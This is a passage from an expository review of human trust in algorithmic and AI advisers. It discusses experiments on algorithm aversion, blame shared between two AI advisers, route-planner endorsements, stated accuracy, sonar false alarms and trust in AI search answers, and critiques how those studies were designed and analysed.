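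According to a literature overview in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), both attitudes occur, depending on the context, and aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Experts may have more reason to prefer their own judgment, and they can also spot more of the algorithm's errors. Comparing experts with lay people before either group has seen the algorithm make an error could show which of these explains the difference.

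Researchers also use the term "algorithm aversion" for different things. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and counts every rejection of correct advice from a decision aid as aversion. The rates were almost the same, 44.4% at West Point and 45.1% among the public. The paper calls this measure narrow. Someone may reject correct advice because she is confident in her own wrong answer, and she might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. The percentages therefore do not test the 2015 claim that seeing an aid make an error causes people to avoid it.

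### Blame when several systems give advice

An error lowers a user's trust in a system only if the user holds that system responsible. A dispatcher with one route planner can easily tell what to blame if she learns at once that its route was bad. This is harder when one program forecasts the traffic, another chooses the routes, and she hears only at the end of the day that deliveries were late. If she blames the wrong program, she will trust it less than it deserves and go on trusting the faulty one.

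Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send for defence, and another recommended how many to send for attack. Both advisers were real machine-learning systems, though the researchers deliberately used poorly trained versions in the easiest games. Players could see the running score, but each result depended on a series of decisions, and the final score took up to seven minutes to appear. The analysis covers 26 people who each played six games.

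Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send out too many aircraft at once, and too early, while players scored higher when they launched defenders late and gradually. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack made less difference to the score. A player who wanted to improve after a bad game should therefore have looked first at her defence.

After bad games, many players who had attacked early attacked later in the next game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They did this much less often after good games. Parakh and Feigh think these players misplaced the blame, changing the part of their play that followed the attack adviser although they had lost more through their defence. They suggest that players may have associated a loss with too little defence and held aircraft back from the attack as a precaution.

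The evidence for blame is indirect because the analysis uses only players' moves. It leaves out their ratings of trust in each adviser and their reports of completely wrong suggestions, both collected after every game. A player could attack later without thinking less of the attack adviser. Many players who had followed the defence adviser's preferred timing also changed their strategy after a bad game, so they did not simply ignore the defence. However, Parakh and Feigh found that these players often failed to move towards the timing that worked best.

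The difficulty of the game also changed between rounds, and the quality of the advice sometimes changed too. Bad results were more common in the hardest games, and an easier game usually followed. Some changes in strategy may therefore have been responses to the new opponents rather than to the previous defeat. Parakh and Feigh also caution that the strategy they treat as best scored well in these games but was not proven to be optimal.

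Players in the naval game misplaced blame, but in Muir and Moray's process plant, distrust of one component did not spread to an independent one. The plant's operators could see which pump had failed, whereas both advisers in the naval game contributed to a single score. The player and the AI also shared a score in the chess experiment, where people blamed themselves. Separate scores for defence and attack would show players where they had lost points. If they then changed their defence after a bad defence score, and trusted only the defence adviser less, that would show that the combined score had caused the misplaced blame.

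## Trust formed from other people's opinions, stated accuracy and displayed routes

A dispatcher can see when a car arrives, but she rarely learns whether another route would have been faster. On her first day with a new route planner, she hasn't even seen any arrivals. *Antecedents of system trust*, a book chapter, gives the similar example of someone buying a first car, who has little to go on when judging the salesperson. Before the dispatcher has seen the planner make an error, her trust can change because of the routes it shows on the map, her colleagues' opinions or perhaps a brochure that states its accuracy.

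### Quick rules and careful study

To explain how people combine such information, de Vries and Midden borrowed the heuristic-systematic model (Chen and Chaiken, 1999) from research on persuasion. In this model, people form opinions in two ways. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "the majority is always right" or "experts can be trusted". In systematic processing, they study all the available evidence, which takes more effort.

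People use the quick rules by default and add careful study if they are less sure of their opinion than they want to be. The confidence they want is the model's sufficiency threshold. Suppose a dispatcher hears that most users like the planner, and this makes her 60% sure of her opinion of it. That may be enough for delivering flowers. For ambulances, she might want to be 90% sure, and the 30-point gap gives her a reason to examine the routes closely.

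When people both apply a quick rule and study the evidence carefully, the careful study can weaken the rule's influence, especially if the evidence plainly contradicts the rule. If the evidence agrees with the rule, their effects can add up. If the evidence is ambiguous, the rule can bias how people interpret it. For example, they might judge an odd detour to be clever if a popular planner chose it, but clumsy if an unpopular planner chose the same one. The invented trust ratings below show how a researcher could distinguish these cases.

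| | Majority endorses the planner | Minority endorses it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any routes | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Routes weaken the effect of the endorsement | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Poor routes and the endorsement add up | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Endorsement biases the view of ambiguous routes | 5.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

### Four route planners in London

In the London experiment of 2003, each participant worked with four simulated route planners that looked identical but supposedly used different algorithms. De Vries and Midden presented two as endorsed by a majority and two by a minority. In each pair, one planner consistently favoured main roads, while the other picked its routes at random from a set of alternatives. Participants rated their trust before and after using each planner.

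Before participants saw any routes, they trusted the planners with majority endorsement much more. The F statistics imply that the average gap in trust was about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the gap across participants. This ratio fell to 0.4 after participants had used the planners.

After participants saw a planner keep to main roads, the endorsement no longer had a significant effect on their trust. When the planner chose routes at random, trust fell, but participants still trusted the planner with majority endorsement more. Forgetting the endorsement cannot explain why its effect disappeared with the regular routes, because participants would have forgotten it just as easily with the random ones.

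The paper reports 24 participants, but almost all its tests have 31 degrees of freedom for error, which implies 32 participants in this design. The effect sizes above assume 32 and would be slightly larger with 24. One test, which tested whether the effect of endorsement shrank with random routes, has 23 degrees of freedom, which fits 24 participants. Its result is not significant with either number (p is about 0.10).

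De Vries and Midden analysed the regular and random routes separately and did not report a test of the difference between them. Such a test is needed because an effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even when its size hardly differs between them. A rough calculation from their statistics suggests that the effect of endorsement shrank more with regular routes (t is about 2.4). The calculation assumes that the two changes were equally variable and unrelated.

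With regular routes, ratings rose for the planners with minority endorsement and fell by about the same amount for those with majority endorsement, so average trust did not rise. The abstract mentions only that regular routes weakened the effect of a negative endorsement, but the results show the same for a positive one. The higher average trust in the regular planners seems to come mainly from a drop in trust in the random planners.

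#### How well the model fits

The result for regular routes matches De Vries and Midden's prediction that such routes would weaken the endorsement's influence. Their account of the random routes is less convincing. They argue that participants used the endorsement to make sense of the confusing routes, which matches the model's description of bias, yet they conclude that the effects of endorsement and routes added up. If the endorsement had biased participants' view of the routes, the gap in trust between majority and minority endorsements should have widened, and there is no sign that it did. Additive effects fit the ratings better, but in the model effects add up when the rule and the evidence agree. Random routes that lower trust agree with a minority endorsement but conflict with a majority one.

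A model with three possible outcomes can fit many results after the fact. De Vries and Midden write that their data are insufficient to validate it for system trust, and that testing it requires varying people's motivation. Everyone in the London experiment could stake credits on the routes. If half the participants had nothing at stake, the model predicts that they would pay less attention to the routes and continue to rely on the endorsement.

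Participants lost their stake if the planner's route was supposedly slower than it should have been, and doubled it if the route was faster. The paper treats the lines on the map as the only feedback but does not report when participants learned the results of their bets. If they learned them after each trial, they had outcome feedback, and the experiment did not study trust formed without it.

### Routes that look plausible

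In 2015, De Vries and colleagues reported three more studies with a route planner, measuring trust by ratings and by the credits participants staked. In the first, process feedback alone changed how strongly other people's endorsements affected trust. In the second, as in the London experiment, consistent routes overrode the endorsements but inconsistent ones did not.

The third study also examined face validity, meaning how plausible the routes looked. Participants trusted the planner more when its routes looked plausible. Route consistency had largely the same effect whether or not the routes looked plausible, so people seem to respond to how regularly a planner behaves as well as to how its individual routes look.

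Stakes are a useful check on ratings, although they also reflect people's attitude to risk. Under the rules of the London experiment, someone who cared only about average winnings would stake everything if she thought the planner was more likely to win than lose, and nothing otherwise.

#### Regular does not mean good

The rule a planner follows may not be a good one. Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic, and each occurs half the time. A back road always takes 30 minutes.

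| Planner | How it looks on the map | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the main road | Regular | 30 minutes |
| Picks either road at random | Irregular | 30 minutes |
| Takes whichever road is faster in current traffic | Irregular | 25 minutes |

The regular planner is no faster than the random one, and the best planner looks just as erratic as the random one to anyone who cannot see the traffic. People who base their trust on regularity would therefore trust the wrong planner, even after watching all three operate.

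Judging a route by how plausible it looks has a similar weakness. The map can reveal some bad planners, such as one whose route circles the same block twice. But a direct route through the centre may be the slowest way across town and still look sensible to someone who doesn't know the area, so a plausible appearance isn't evidence that the route is good.

De Vries and colleagues suggest designing systems so that novices can draw conclusions about how the systems work, because this may foster initial trust. This is reasonable advice for a good planner that people would otherwise ignore. But it would also raise trust in a bad planner, and a user who never learns the outcomes would have no reason to correct the mistake.

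However, direct information does not always displace what people hear from others. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) studied trust between people. Participants repeatedly exchanged money with a trustworthy or untrustworthy partner and read short descriptions of how the partner had treated someone else. In all four studies, the descriptions affected participants' impressions and behaviour despite their substantial first-hand experience. That experience showed them real outcomes, unlike the lines on the London map. A description of what someone did may be harder to set aside than a bare statement of majority opinion. People may also see a partner's treatment of others as a sign of how the partner will behave later, but not see a planner's popularity as a sign of how good its next route will be.

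### Trust that does not change the choice

De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, also recorded whether people handed over the task by choosing automatic rather than manual mode, which the ratings and stakes do not show. In their first experiment, participants received a positive or negative evaluation of a route planner and learned whether a majority or a minority held a favourable opinion of it. Positive evaluations raised trust and negative ones lowered it, but neither changed the choice of mode. Whether the favourable opinion was held by a majority or a minority had no effect.

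In the second experiment, the planner did not display its routes, and the researchers studied only the consensus cue. This time the cue affected both trust and the choice of mode.

De Vries and Midden suggest that the routes on the screen interfered with the consensus cue in the first experiment, because seeing the routes let participants draw their own conclusions. This agrees with what happened to endorsements in London. But the second experiment apparently removed the evaluations as well as the routes. An evaluation tells people more than a majority does, so reading it could have weakened the cue by itself. Testing the routes and the evaluations separately would show which of the two mattered.

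#### Why the evaluations changed only trust

One explanation is that operators weigh their trust against their self-confidence, so a rise in trust may not be enough to change their choice. For example, a participant might rate her own ability at 6 and prefer manual control, which the logistic formula represents as a personal bias of −1.5. If a good evaluation raises her trust from 3 to 5, her chance of choosing automatic mode rises only from 1% to 8%. Most such participants would stay in manual mode whatever they had read. To check this, researchers would need self-confidence ratings and would look for an effect among participants whose trust and self-confidence were nearly equal.

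Timing could also explain why the evaluation affected trust ratings but not the choice of mode. If participants rated their trust soon after the evaluation but chose a mode after watching the planner draw several routes, the evaluation may have lost its influence by then. The second experiment fits this explanation well, because participants saw no routes that could replace the cue before they chose. Having participants rate their trust immediately before each choice would settle this. If the evaluation still affected that rating but not the choice, timing could not be the reason.

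Another explanation is statistical. Trust and behaviour are only moderately related, so a change in trust should produce a smaller change in behaviour, which is harder to detect. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reported a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its recommendations, with trust explaining about 18% of the variance. If an evaluation raised trust by half a standard deviation and affected behaviour only through trust, behaviour would change by about a fifth of a standard deviation at that correlation. An experiment with two groups would need about 63 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting the change in trust, but about 350 in each for the change in behaviour. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation comes from a different task and may not reflect an effect of trust on behaviour.

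In the fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This suggests that trust affects how much people check advice as well as whether they accept it. A count of mode choices would not measure that checking.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A published accuracy figure is also indirect information until users can test it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how its influence changes once users test it. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could revise their own.

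In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the researchers gave the model's accuracy as 60, 70, 90 or 95%, or did not mention it. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models and measured their accuracy on held-out data (cases not used in training). All four models made the same predictions for the 40 cases in the experiment, so any difference between groups had to come from the stated figure. After 20 cases, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

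The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explained before and after this feedback.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Trust rating | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Stated accuracy therefore had only a small effect even at the start, and that effect shrank once people had other evidence. Participants gave both trust ratings at the end, so the feedback could have affected their memory of the first half. The other two measures do not have this problem, and they show the same decline. A 10-cent bonus for each correct prediction had no significant effect.

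The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% when the model's observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%. After the feedback, the stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model score 100%, but had no significant effect on those who had seen it score 55%.

This difference makes sense. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 cases right, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the claim. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is less than one in 10,000. Someone who sees a score that low should conclude that the claim is false, or that the new cases are unlike the ones in the developers' test. In the heuristic-systematic model, such a score would count as evidence that contradicts a quick rule and so weakens the rule's influence.

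By the same reasoning, participants in the first experiment may have abandoned the stated accuracy too quickly. The researchers had told them that it came from a large data set, and 20 cases are few by comparison. Still, developers' data can differ from the cases a user meets, so a cautious user has reason to give her own experience extra weight.

In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected trust whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also still affected trust, even after people had observed an accuracy of 55%. Yin and colleagues think this was because the two stated accuracies were further apart than in the second experiment.

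An exploratory analysis of individual changes in the first two experiments found that people tended to trust the model more after the feedback if it had done better than they had, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. An honest but unrepresentative figure of 95% in the planner's brochure may therefore damage trust more than giving no figure at all.

#### Does any number help?

Before the feedback, participants whom Yin and colleagues had told nothing about the model's accuracy followed it about as often as those told it was 60 or 70% accurate. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that participants in a deception-detection task trusted the machine's predictions more when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even 50%, than when they saw none. Explaining the percentage as a frequency nearly removed the effect of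 the 50% figure.

Perhaps people who see no accuracy figure assume one, and their assumption differs between tasks. A participant might guess that a dating algorithm is right about two thirds of the time but expect much less from a machine that tries to detect lies. People may also use a number as a shortcut, reasoning that a product with published test results must come from serious developers. The effect of the frequency explanation supports the second idea, because the explanation gave people a reason to think about what the number meant.

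He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or their results with it. An overall accuracy figure does not show which answers are wrong.

### Telling operators about false alarms

Overall accuracy also does not show which kind of error a system makes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people at a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images. In some blocks of trials, a simulated target-recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The system had two settings, each correct on 83% of trials.

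| In 100 images, 50 of them with a mine | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines | 11 | 5 |
| Share of rectangles that marked a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images without a mine | 80% | 88% |

Every participant used both settings, but only half learned which one was active and how often it would raise false alarms. Nobody received outcome feedback while using the system. The informed participants trusted it more, although what they had learned was mostly about its errors. The setting had no significant effect on trust. As the last two rows show, the high setting made the rectangles less reliable and their absence more reliable, so neither setting was obviously better.

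Being informed had a modest effect, which explained about 6% of the variance and was just significant (p = 0.040). Participants were wrongly told to expect a false alarm on 12 or 24% of the trials. Those were the rates among images without a mine, and the rates over all trials were 6 and 12%. The printed instructions also describe the high setting as detecting fewer mines, when it actually detected more, though this may be a misprint.

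Participants may have responded less to the figures than to the explanation that came with them. The instructions said their commander had set the false-alarm rate for the mission, so an unnecessary rectangle looked like an accepted drawback of a deliberate choice. Researchers had already raised trust in another aid by explaining why it might err. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling one group only the rates and another only that the commander had chosen the setting.

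Information about the rates also made participants' own decisions steadier. Participants without it reported mines more readily when the system raised more false alarms, while those who had it applied about the same standard in both settings. But the information did not make them better at telling mines from other objects. On average, participants were right on 84% of trials in their second block without the system, compared with 81% and 82% with it. The informed group had come to trust the system even though it was not helping them. Participants' self-confidence was lower with the high setting than in that unaided block.

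### Other users' ratings of AI answers

People who ask a search engine a question rarely find out whether the answer was right, so the same cues matter there. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested these cues in a 2024 experiment on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccination.

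Some participants saw what percentage of users had supposedly found an answer helpful. Percentages between 65 and 95 raised trust and those between 5 and 35 lowered it, even though participants could read the whole answer. In the London study, an endorsement had no effect when the routes were regular, but a layperson may find it harder to judge a paragraph about tax revenue than a route that keeps to main roads.

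References also raised trust, and invalid references raised it as much as valid ones. The invalid ones included broken links and sources that did not exist, which anyone who checked could have noticed. Most participants must have treated the presence of references as enough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which citations increased trust despite weak support, but also cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. Both can be true, since readers can use a source to find an error only if they open it. Li and Aral found that people with greater trust in the AI clicked more but spent less time evaluating its results.

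Another design coloured passages according to how certain the AI was, which lowered trust. Li and Aral conclude that it did so whether the displayed certainty was high or low, but their experiment does not quite support this. One version marked only uncertain passages and the other marked both certain and uncertain ones, so every participant who saw colours saw passages marked as uncertain. Marking only the certain passages might have raised trust, as a high stated accuracy did in the speed-dating experiment.

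Participants also trusted identical text less when they believed AI had written it than when they thought it was ordinary search results. People who often used generative AI were more trusting than those who rarely or never did. Experience may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

Following the majority can be a good rule. Suppose each of 101 users can tell a right answer from a wrong one 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same cue, such as a neat list of references, they will all agree and the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A high rating is therefore most informative when it comes from users who have learned the outcome or checked the answer. The percentages in Li and Aral's experiment changed people's trust even though a computer had drawn them at random.
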